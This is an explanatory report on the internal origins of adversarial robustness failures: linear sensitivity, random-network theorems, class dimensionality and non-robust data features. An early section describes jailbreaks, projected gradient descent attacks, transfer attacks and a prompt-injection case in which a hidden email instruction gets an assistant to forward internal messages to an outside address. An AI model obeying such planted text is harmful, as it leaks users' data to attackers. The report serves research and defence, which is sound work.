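# Internal origins of robustness failures in neural networks

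## What a robustness failure is and how it could come from inside a network

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. Training gradually changes its many adjustable values, called weights, until it produces the outputs its developers want, such as the right label for a photograph or a useful answer to a question. A robustness failure is a wrong or forbidden output that results when someone changes an input in a way that should not matter. It can happen even in a network that does very well on ordinary inputs.

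An altered input that causes one network to fail often has no effect on another, so the explanation must include something about the network as well as the change to the input. Researchers have proposed several possible explanations, including the geometry of large inputs and fragile patterns in the training data.

### The parts of a network

A network is made of layers. The first layer takes in a list of numbers (for a photograph, the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel) and computes a new list from it. Each later layer does the same with the list before it, and the last layer produces an output, such as a probability for each possible label. The lists between the input and the output are the network's activations, and each number is the activation of one neuron. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results, and passes the sum through a simple function,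 such as one that turns negative values into zero.

In convolutional networks, which are often used for images, many neurons apply the same weights at different places in the image. Together, these neurons form a channel, which might respond to an edge or a patch of fur wherever it appears. Most language models are transformers, which split text into short pieces and keep a list of activations for each piece, called the residual stream. Each layer takes this list as input and adds its result to it. An attention head is a part of a transformer layer that carries information from one piece of text to another, such as from a name to a later pronoun. In this report, a component is any part of a network that a researcher can change separately, whether a neuron, a channel, a head or a whole layer.

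Single neurons do not correspond neatly to single properties of the input. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) builds on a widely used hypothesis that a property of the input, such as "is in French", corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. A direction is a fixed pattern of higher and lower values across many neurons. Under this hypothesis, a layer's activations are roughly a sum of such directions, each scaled by how strongly its property is present. These directions are the network's internal features. Researchers have found them for languages, board-game positions and geographic places, and shifting the activations along them changes the output, which is good evidence that the network uses them. Directions also count as components, and a layer can hold more of them than it has dimensions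 if they overlap, which is called superposition.

### An altered image, a jailbreak and an injection

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the network makes a mistake, while a person sees no relevant change. In the standard case, pixel changes too faint to notice make a classifier label a photograph of a dog as a truck. Researchers have known of such images for more than a decade.

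Language models fail in ways that look different on the surface. One such failure is the jailbreak. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as help with a cyberattack, and a jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply anyway, perhaps by setting the same request inside a story.

In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. An attacker plants text in material that the model will read, and the model follows it as an instruction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction to send a month of internal messages to an outside address. When the user asks the model to summarise the inbox, the model reads the instruction and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as though the user had requested it. The attacker does not have to pick a target, because the same email works on any vulnerable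 assistant that summarises it.

### How an attack follows the gradient

For images, researchers set an exact limit on the size of a change, called the perturbation budget, which the attacker may not exceed. Under the L-infinity measure, the limit applies to each pixel value separately. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, the usual L-infinity budget is 8/255, which means that no pixel value may change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range. The L2 measure instead limits the total length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

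The standard way to spend the budget is projected gradient descent. During training, a network has a loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is, and the training program computes the gradient of that loss: for each weight, which way and how strongly a small adjustment would move it. An attacker leaves the weights alone and computes the gradient for the input. For every pixel, this tells the attacker whether brightening or darkening it would make the network more wrong. The attacker moves each pixel a small step in the harmful direction, pulls back any pixel that has left the budget, and repeats from the new image. One step looks like this:

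x′ = clip(x + α · sign(∇L))

Here x is the current image, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, α is the step size, and "clip" is the operation that pulls the image back. The procedure doesn't require any understanding of what the image shows, because the gradient, computed using the network's weights, gives the direction of each step.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack found within the budget. Ideally it would count only images that no allowed change could make the network misclassify. Nobody can search every possible change, so the measured figure is an upper bound that a better attack can only lower, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. Most published figures come from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

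An attacker needs access to a network's weights to follow the gradient, but can often attack the network without them. An attack built against one network can also work on another, which is called transfer, so it may be enough to build the attack against a substitute. Text attacks transfer too. The security company Gray Swan collected prompt injections from public competitions and kept 1,804 that worked well across different models. Anthropic used these as the test for its system card.

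The main defence is adversarial training, in which the training program attacks each image and then adjusts the weights so that the network gets the attacked version right. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write this as a minimum over a maximum. The inner maximisation looks for the allowed change with the highest loss, and the outer minimisation looks for weights that make that loss small on average over the data. With the usual ten attack steps per image, one round of training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Developers now do something similar with language models. OpenAI trained a separate model, GPT-Red, to write prompt injections, and then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6.

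### Three meanings of "internal"

To say that a failure comes from inside the network can mean three things, and they need different evidence.

An internal origin can mean that any network with a given architecture has the weakness, whatever it has learned. Researchers can test this on untrained networks, whose weights are still random. These networks haven't learned to give correct answers, so the test measures how far their output moves when the input changes slightly. If it moves about as much as a trained network's output does, training isn't needed to explain the sensitivity.

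It can also mean that training put the weakness there. To test that, researchers keep the network's architecture fixed and change the data or the training method. Salvatore and colleagues report that an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier got 94.78% of unaltered images right but had a robust accuracy of 0%, while a network from the same broad family reached 71.07% after training for robustness. The two networks differ in more than their training, but architecture is unlikely to account for a gap of that size. Even if they differed only in training, the comparison would not show whether adversarial training removes a flaw that ordinary training creates, or suppresses one that every network with that architecture starts with and ordinary training leaves in place. Only results from untrained networks can distinguish between these explanations.

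The last meaning is that a particular component is responsible for the weakness. The test is to remove or neutralise that component and see whether the failure goes away while ordinary performance survives. Ordinary performance matters because a badly damaged network may stop giving the forbidden output only because it has stopped giving any useful output.

All three can be true of one failure. The shape might make a weakness possible, the data might determine what form it takes, and one layer might account for most of it. Finding one cause also doesn't rule out others. Stevinson and colleagues attribute some attacks to overlapping internal features. They call this overlap sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, so a network without it can still be vulnerable for some other reason.

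A failure of this kind usually needs both the attacker's input and a weakness inside the network. If the email did not contain the hidden line, the assistant would summarise the inbox as asked. If the line were there but the model were different, the result might be just as harmless. Anthropic's figures show such a difference between models. With fifteen attempts, an attacker using the Gray Swan injections succeeded 1.0% of the time against Claude Fable 5.1, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most models from other companies. (The comparison is between whole products with different safeguards, so the networks themselves may differ by less.) We can ask which internal weakness contributed and still blame the attacker, because identifying a cause is different from assigning blame.

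### Where robustness stands in 2026

Image classifiers have become more robust, but progress is far from complete. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, the field's main public leaderboard, with ordinary classifiers. The table lists the most robust model for each dataset and budget. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, compared with ten in CIFAR-10, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger photographs.

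| Images and budget | Robust accuracy | Same model, unaltered images | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

The best defended ImageNet model still fails on more than a third of images under attacks that change each pixel value by less than 2%, and its defense also lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. Part of that drop arises because the models being compared have different architectures. When Bunzel matched each robust ImageNet model with an ordinary one of the same architecture, the robust models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

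Salvatore and colleagues write that networks are "still nowhere near as robust" as human vision. The right target is a little below 100% accuracy, however. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues showed people CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy on attacked images levels off near 90%. In roughly one case in ten, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. Those images are not adversarial examples in the sense defined above, so a network makes no error when it gives them a different label. The best CIFAR-10 model is still about fifteen points less accurate than people on attacked images.

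Robust accuracy also measures only how a classifier handles small changes to existing photographs. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that each got opposite answers from two of four robust ImageNet classifiers. They then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The people largely agreed with one another, and the majority view of the others predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time. Each classifier predicted it between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be near 50%, because anyone who agrees with one classifier disagrees with the other, but one of the four could still have done much better than the rest. The results for 17 other robust models are more informative, because those models weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual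 people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

There is no agreed limit on how much of a text an attacker may change, since an attacker can rewrite a whole prompt, so testers of language models count successful attacks or measure the effort they take. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it has tested. Computer Weekly reported that the time the institute's testers needed to find them rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of attempts on the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

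Defences against prompt injection have also improved fast but still have gaps. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of the attacks that GPT-Red delivered directly in the chat and 3.77% of those hidden in outside content. The lower figure calls for some caution because OpenAI had trained the model on GPT-Red's injections. At a security conference in June, Ariel Fogel of the software-security foundation OWASP still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Anthropic warns that a good score against a fixed list of known attacks can give false confidence, for much the same reason that measured robust accuracy is an upper bound. In its tests of web-browsing assistants, attacks that testers had first developed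 against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, still succeeded against newer models that had no extra safeguards.

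## Fragility from high-dimensional inputs and untrained weights

The simplest account of robustness failures attributes them to the number of inputs a network has, rather than to anything it has learned. An image network adds up very many inputs, so changes too small to see in any one of them can add up to a large change in the sum. If this fully explains the failures, a network with random weights should already be fragile, and no particular component is responsible.

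### Many small changes that add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that deep networks are fragile because they are close to linear, meaning that the output is nearly a weighted sum of the inputs. Researchers had at first suspected the opposite, that the networks failed because they were too irregular.

Take a single neuron that reads a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. With three numbers per pixel it has 150,528 inputs. Suppose that every weight is 0.01 in size, some positive and some negative, and that an attacker may change each input by 2/255 of its range. The attacker raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers the others, so that every change pushes the sum the same way:

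150,528 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 11.8

If the changes have random signs instead, most of them cancel. Their typical total grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

√150,528 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 0.03

The coordinated change is 388 times as large as the change from random noise, although no single input moves any further. If the signs of the weights are random, the neuron's sum for an ordinary image is around 2, which is much smaller than the change from the attack and much larger than the change from random noise.

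Goodfellow and colleagues turned the argument into an attack that takes one step along the sign of the gradient. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, changing each pixel by a quarter of its range made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of test images. A network trained on digits with random changes of the same size still misclassified 86.2% of attacked images. This is expected if random changes cancel, because the training images then include nothing like the attack's coordinated change.

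The arithmetic exaggerates how fast the problem grows with image size, since it keeps the weights at 0.01 however many there are. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, pointed out that developers normally give a neuron smaller starting weights when it has more inputs, around 1/√d for d inputs. The effect of a coordinated change then grows with √d instead of d. In the example, the weights would be about 0.0026, and the attack would move the sum by about 3. That is still larger than the sum for an ordinary image, which would shrink in proportion to about 0.5. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the √d growth for the starting weights of almost all the feedforward architectures then in use.

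Researchers dispute whether a deep network behaves enough like a single weighted sum for the linear explanation to hold. Many networks are made of linear pieces joined at kinks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that in trained networks, the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses more of these pieces than a path in a random direction does, and concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. That conclusion goes further than the finding, because a path can cross many slight kinks while the network's overall slope along it stays about the same.

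Salvatore and colleagues raise a related difficulty. Attacks that take many steps work better than attacks that take one, but the extra steps would gain nothing on an exactly linear network. Trained networks seem to be close enough to linear that one step often works, while deviating enough for further steps to help.

### Fragile before any training

Random networks allow a cleaner test, because mathematicians can prove theorems about them. These theorems concern networks that choose between two classes by the sign of a single output number, so an attack succeeds if it flips the sign.

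Daniely and Schacham proved the first such theorem for the L2 measure in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). It covers networks in which every neuron is connected to the whole previous layer and each layer is much narrower than the one before. With random weights, for almost any input x, some change of length roughly ‖x‖/√d flips the network's answer, where ‖x‖ is the length of the input and d is the number of input values. ‖x‖/√d is the typical size of one input value. For an image whose pixel values are typically 0.5, a change of length around 0.5 (times some constant) is therefore enough, however many pixels there are. With 150,528 inputs, that is about 1/388 of the length of the image.

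The theorem holds for any collection of inputs, including collections that some other classifier could separate robustly, so the fragility comes from the network and not from the data.

Later proofs removed most of the restrictions. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, allowed a wide range of layer widths, and Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, dropped the upper limit on width altogether. Bartlett and colleagues also found an exception. If the number of layers grows fast enough with the size of the input, a random network gives nearly the same output for everything, so a small change can't flip it. (Such a network is robust and useless.)

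*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) later proved that random convolutional networks also have adversarial examples, but gave no method for finding them. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, February 2026) proved that a single gradient step finds them, flipping the output with a probability of at least 95%. For typical inputs, the step has a length of order ‖x‖/√d, which is essentially the smallest distance possible.

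Their proof goes in three steps:

1. The output is small. The random contributions largely cancel, so the output is no larger than some constant a.
2. The gradient is large. Its length is at least some constant C, so in one direction the output changes quickly.
3. The gradient is nearly constant nearby. Within a distance of 2a/C from the input, it changes by at most C/3.

Suppose the output is positive and the attacker walks downhill. By the last two steps the slope is at least 2C/3 everywhere in that region, so over a distance of 2a/C the output falls by at least

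(2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3

This is more than a, so the output has changed sign. Neither a nor C depends on the size of the image, while the length of the image grows with √d, and so the change becomes relatively smaller as images get larger. (This is the argument for a continuous walk. A single step needs some extra work.)

The theorem requires that the number of layers be fixed and that the number of channels not grow too much from one layer to the next. Every layer, including the input, must also have at least some multiple of the logarithm of the number of positions in the image as its number of channels. A colour photograph has only three channels, so it isn't obvious that ordinary image networks qualify. The function that each neuron applies to its sum must be smooth, which excludes ReLU, the common function that turns negative values into zero. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that the result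 also holds for ReLU.

Even without these conditions, the theorems would not show that an architecture makes fragility unavoidable, because they describe nearly all random choices of weights, and training produces a very unusual choice. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a large enough network with one hidden layer can approximate any function, including a robust one. The theorems do show that the sensitivity is present before training, so ordinary training doesn't have to create it.

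The theory covers networks with random weights, and Bartlett and colleagues left open whether networks stay nearly linear after training. Daniely and Schacham ran a small experiment on networks trained to tell odd digits from even ones. They scaled each image to a length of 28 and, for most images, found an adversarial example a few units away, compared with the distance of about one that the theory suggests. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that if they kept training after the training loss had reached its minimum, accuracy sometimes improved a little, but robustness fell sharply.

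### How much of image space a class fills

Salvatore and colleagues studied the set of all images that a trained network would confidently assign to a class such as "cat". A CIFAR-10 image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, one for each input value. They started from an image of random noise, followed the gradient that raised the probability of "cat", and stopped when that probability passed 90%. They repeated this up to a million times to collect samples from the set.

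They measured the dimension of the cloud mainly with the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along perpendicular directions, it is

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

This measure equals the number of directions if the samples vary equally along all of them, and 1 if they vary along only one. For an ordinary classifier it was about 3,060 out of 3,072. For real photographs of one class it was about 10, and a second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave about 20. The gap was larger on ImageNet, where the classifier's figure was over 130,000 out of 150,528 and the photographs' figure was about 20.

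Salvatore and colleagues propose that this is where adversarial examples come from. A class that fills nearly all of image space must lie close to every image, including images of other things. To make the idea precise they replaced the class with an ellipsoid of dimension d, placed at random in a space of D dimensions, and estimated the average squared distance from a random point:

distance² ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

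The 1/6 is the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. The ellipsoid has no width in D − d directions, so nothing reduces that difference there. In the other d directions, it extends part of the way towards the point, by its effective radius R. With D = 3,072, Salvatore and colleagues put the squared distance at about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid and about 50 for one that spans every dimension.

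The formula also implies that a class has to be wide as well as high-dimensional to come close to every point. If R is zero, the squared distance is D/6, or 512, whatever the value of d. The ellipsoid makes the idea plausible, but the class is still too far away for an attacker to reach. A squared distance of 50 is a length of about 7, while the usual budget of 8/255 per pixel value allows a length of at most 1.7.

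The test on real networks used 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers of varying robustness. The more robust ones had lower dimensions, down to a participation ratio of about 250, and their classes lay further from random starting points. Distances from real photographs, where attacks start, showed the same pattern. Nobody had trained these networks to reduce the dimension, so the prediction could have failed.

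It is less clear whether dimension explains the fragility or just restates it. The sampling procedure is itself an attack that starts from noise, with no limit on how much it can change the image. If a network is so fragile that a tiny change turns noise into a confident "cat", the samples will be barely altered noise, and noise varies equally in all directions. The same formula would give about 3,063 for a million images of pure noise, so the figure of 3,060 may reflect little more than the short distance the search moved from its starting point. Goodfellow and colleagues similarly found in 2014 that a single gradient step from random noise produced an image their network classified as a chosen CIFAR-10 class 75.3% of the time on average.

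The samples from robust networks suggest that the measure captures something more. In one of the most robust networks, the deer class had a participation ratio of only 80 and its samples looked like deer, while samples from high-dimensional classes looked like noise. Still, the comparison across the 18 networks is a correlation, and adversarial training could lower the dimension and raise robust accuracy through separate mechanisms. The correlation is also imperfect, since one network with a robust accuracy of 43.21% still had a ratio of 3,016 for frogs, nearly the same as a network with no robustness. A better test would be to train networks directly for lower dimension and see whether they became robust.

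### Larger images

If having more inputs makes a network easier to fool, the same pictures should be easier to attack at a higher resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested this with 192 networks. They took photographs of seeds, photographs of food, and pictures from ten AI image generators, and shrank each picture to four sizes between 64 and 400 pixels across. Each network learned to classify one collection at one size. The researchers then measured the mean squared change per input value that was enough to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

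For the most robust network at each size, that figure fell by a factor of about 6 on the food photographs and more than 20 on the generated pictures. In every collection, larger images were easier to attack by this measure. But the larger images have 39 times as many inputs, and the theory for random networks predicts that the *total* length of the change stays about constant. The table converts the measurements for one architecture, ResNet-50, into total lengths.

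| Images | Training | Length at 64 pixels | Length at 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Ordinary | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| Food | Adversarial | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Generated pictures | Ordinary | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Generated pictures | Adversarial | 0.80 | 0.32 |

The lengths change by less than a factor of three, so the theory's predicted scale remains roughly right even after training. But whether they grow or shrink depends on the task, which the number of inputs can't explain. Networks trained to tell image generators apart, a task that probably relies on faint traces, became more fragile even in total length. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that the effect of input size persisted after training, but it weakened and eventually vanished as they penalised large gradients more strongly.

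The experiments also count against a different geometric theory, which attributes fragility to the data. If the images of each class were spread smoothly over the space of possible images, then in high dimensions almost every image would lie near a boundary, and any classifier would be fragile. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume of a box around each class and found that it shrank at least exponentially as the number of inputs grew, so real classes are far too concentrated for this theory to apply. The exact volumes mean little, however, because the researchers had to add many altered copies of each image to make the estimate. The experiments also don't show how much of the effect of input size comes from geometry, from the data or from the architecture.

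### Robust networks and transferred attacks

The number of inputs can't explain why one trained network is more robust than another, since networks that take the same images have the same number of inputs. In 2014, adversarial training cut the success rate of the one-step attack on Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier from 89.4% to 17.9%, although both versions of the classifier took the same 784 pixels. Later attacks are much stronger than that one. The theorems on random weights don't explain the difference either, because they imply the same kind of fragility for nearly every network of a given shape.

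Transfer between networks is even harder to explain, because attacks should hardly transfer at all if fragility came only from high dimensions and random weights. Two networks with independent random weights have gradients that point in unrelated directions, which are almost exactly perpendicular in a space of 150,528 dimensions. An attack built against one neuron in the earlier example would move that neuron's sum by 11.8, but it would move the sum of a neuron with independent weights by only about 0.03, no more than random noise would.

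Trained networks behave quite differently. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve digit classifiers from different random starting weights and averaged their outputs. An attack designed against all twelve caused the averaged classifier to make errors 91.1% of the time, and an attack designed against just one of them still did so 87.9% of the time. They attributed this to networks learning similar weights when trained on the same task. In another test, they altered images to attack a deep network and gave the same images to a simple linear classifier. When both models misclassified an image, their wrong answers matched 84.6% of the time.

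The twelve networks did not share their starting weights, so their common weakness must have come from training. They could all have learned the same fragile patterns in the data, or packed their internal features into too few dimensions in similar ways.

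## Fragile patterns that training picks up from data

Networks trained on the same photographs often fail on the same attacked images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces this shared weakness to the photographs. According to the paper, images contain patterns that predict the right label but that a tiny change can reverse. People can't see these patterns, but training for accuracy favours anything that predicts the label.

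Fragile patterns learned from data explain much of what happens in a standard attack. But some attacks don't use them, and training can also produce a fragile network even when the data would support a robust one.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as a score for how furry the image looks. A feature in this sense belongs to the input, unlike an internal feature. They scale every feature so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

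E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

Here E is the average over the data. A feature is robustly useful if it still predicts the label after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature helps classify unaltered images, but under attack its average correlation with the correct label becomes negative, so it tends to indicate the wrong class.

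An invented example shows how a feature can be both very useful and fragile. In this example, CIFAR-10-sized pictures of cats contain a faint pattern that raises or lowers each of the 3,072 input values by 0.01, and pictures of dogs contain the opposite pattern. Each value also varies randomly by about 0.1, which hides the pattern from a person. A neuron that adds the values the cat pattern raises and subtracts those it lowers gets a total of about +31 for cats and −31 for dogs, give or take 5.5, so its total almost always separates the two. After scaling, the feature's usefulness is 0.98 out of a possible 1. But an attacker with the usual limit of 8/255 can move every value by 0.031, three times the size of the pattern. This lowers the total for a cat from +31 to −66, and the scaled average under attack is −2.1.

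This is the same arithmetic as in the linear explanation, but Ilyas and colleagues add that different networks have similar weights because the weights match a pattern in the data. Ordinary training does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features, because both lower the loss. Adversarial training discourages reliance on non-robust features because it measures the loss after the attack, when relying on them makes the output worse.

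### Filtering the training images

If fragile patterns in the training images cause the weakness, ordinary training on images without them should produce a more robust network. Nobody can list the patterns, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter:

1. They took a CIFAR-10 training image, such as a frog, and recorded the activations it produced in the robust network's last layer before the output.
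2. They picked another training image at random and adjusted it by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activations.
3. They gave the adjusted image the label "frog".

The adjusted image contains whatever the robust network picks up from the frog. Everything else in it comes from an unrelated picture, so it shouldn't help predict the label. For comparison, Ilyas and colleagues built another dataset in the same way, using an ordinary network instead of the robust one. They then trained new networks on each dataset and tested them on the original test images.

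| Training images | Training | Unaltered images | L2 0.25 | L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Filtered through robust network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Filtered through ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the images raised robust accuracy from 0% to 21.85% at the larger budget. The filtered images also worked for networks of a different architecture, so they weren't just copying the robust network's weights. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Discussion and Author Responses* that no standard ingredient of training, such as gradient descent or a particular architecture, makes networks fragile regardless of the data.

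That conclusion requires only that there was some improvement, and the improvement was limited. Adversarial training on the original images did far better. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the experiment with AutoAttack, a stronger test, and measured a slightly lower figure for the filtered images, 18.93% at the larger budget.

### Training on images with the wrong labels

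Ilyas and colleagues also did the reverse, building a dataset in which only fragile patterns could predict the label. They attacked each training image so that an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then labeled it with that class. An image that still looked like a dog might now be labeled "frog". They trained a new network on only these images and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

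When the wrong classes were chosen at random, the new network got 63.3% of CIFAR-10 test images right, compared with 10% for guessing. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, it got 87.9% right. A person would have seen almost no connection between the training pictures and their labels.

With random labels, however, a network might also learn from robust features. An attack towards "frog" can make an image very slightly more frog-like in robust ways, and since the visible content no longer predicts the label, even this slight change could be enough to learn from. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that this effect accounted for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in one version of the experiment.

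Another version of the experiment rules out this alternative explanation. Ilyas and colleagues shifted every label by one place in the list of classes, so that all dogs became "frog" and all cats became "deer". Robust features then always predicted the wrong class, and a small attack could not reverse them. A network that relied on those features would call a real dog a frog and get almost every test image wrong. The trained network instead got 43.7% right, and 64.4% on the nine-class ImageNet. This is the best evidence that standard attacks work by changing patterns that also help to classify ordinary images.

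The result also appears in medical images. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, trained networks on attacked images with randomly chosen labels. The networks reached 59.24% accuracy on tissue images, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. Goh's loophole applies here too, so some of that accuracy may come from robust features.

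Mouton and colleagues also measured what a network gains and loses by using fragile patterns. On the tissue images, adversarial training reduced accuracy from 88.55% to 76.08%. When they blurred the test images or added noise and other distortions, it raised accuracy from 24.89% to 45.78%. Non-robust features thus seem to help mainly when new images closely resemble the training images. (The chest X-rays were an exception, since adversarial training didn't improve accuracy on distorted images there.)

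### Attacks that transfer and attacks that don't

If two networks have learned the same fragile pattern, an attack that reverses it should fool both. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on the images with shifted labels, which they had made by attacking a ResNet-50 network. Attacks on ResNet-50 transferred most often to the architectures that learned most from those images. With only five architectures, the trend is rough, but it fits the idea that transfer depends on shared patterns.

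Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, tested the connection more directly by building attacks that don't transfer. A usual targeted attack changes an image x, with true class y, into an image x′ that network f assigns to a chosen wrong class t. Nakkiran trained ten more networks f₁ to f₁₀ on the same data and minimised

L(f, x′, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

where L is the loss. The first term is small when the target network gives the wrong answer, and the average is small when the other ten still give the right one. These attacks succeeded against their target 98.6% of the time but transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Standard attacks with the same budget of 8/255 transferred 52.1% of the time.

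Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with shifted labels. A new network trained on standard attacks got 23.7% of the unaltered test images right. One trained on the attacks that don't transfer got 2.5% right and gave the shifted label for 75.9%. It had learned, for example, to label things that look like dogs as "frog". These attacks therefore contained almost nothing that helps to classify real images.

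A network can become fragile even when the data contain no fragile pattern. Nakkiran made images that were either all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. On a scale from −1 for black to +1 for white, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. But a network that trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, failed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The network was robust after one pass through the data and became fragile as it fitted the wrong labels.

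Nakkiran also objected to the definition of a non-robust feature. Because a feature can be any function, one can alter a robust feature so that it gives the same value on every real image but the opposite value at a point very close to each one. The new feature is useful and non-robust, so every dataset has non-robust features by definition. This is a fair criticism of the mathematics, but it doesn't undermine the experiment with shifted labels, because such an artificial feature would not have helped a new network classify real images.

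In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues said that they had never meant to rule out other causes of adversarial examples. They claimed that fixing such bugs won't be enough as long as networks also learn useful but fragile patterns. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's attacks fit their own trend, since a new network learns nothing from attacks that don't transfer.

Both kinds of attack therefore exist, and Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how common each is. For each network they attacked, they trained four more from different starting weights. They compared the four networks' average output before and after each successful attack, and divided the change by the typical difference in output between real images of the two classes. A score near 1 means the attack affected the other networks about as much as a real image of the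 wrong class would. They call attacks that score near 0 adversarial bugs, because these affected only the network they targeted.

On CIFAR-10, 64.3% of successful attacks with a tiny budget of 1/255 scored below 0.1. At 3/255 the share was 39.6%, and at the usual 8/255 it was 0.2%. At that budget, standard attacks almost always change something that other networks also use, although Nakkiran's results show that an attacker who looks for bugs can still find them. (The score can't distinguish a pattern in the data from any other weakness that the networks share, such as one due to their common architecture.)

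The two weaknesses also respond to different remedies. Crawford and colleagues tried a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. At 1/255, it cut the share of attacks scoring below 0.1 to 27.8%. But the smallest change that fooled the network through patterns it shared with the other networks had an average L2 length of 0.38 with or without the method. Adversarial training raised that length to 1.61.

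### Patterns that depend on the training objective

All these networks learned to predict labels. Li, Wang and colleagues asked whether non-robust features are also useful to networks that learn from images without labels. They trained networks to give similar outputs for two altered copies of a picture, to fill in hidden patches, or to remove noise. For each of these methods, they used images filtered through either a robust or an ordinary network. Then they used the labels to fit a linear classifier to each network's activations, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reached with natural images.

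On CIFAR-10, the lowest of these ratios across all training methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. The gap was wider on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, where non-robust features gave a ratio of 0.645 when the network learned from labels but only 0.074 when it learned by comparing altered copies of images. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one training objective, not real features of the images.

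The results narrow the original account but don't refute it. Ilyas and colleagues' definition requires only that a feature predict the label. The images filtered through an ordinary network still look mostly like the unrelated pictures they started as, so a method that never uses labels can learn the visible content and ignore the faint pattern. A low score therefore doesn't show that the pattern contains no information.

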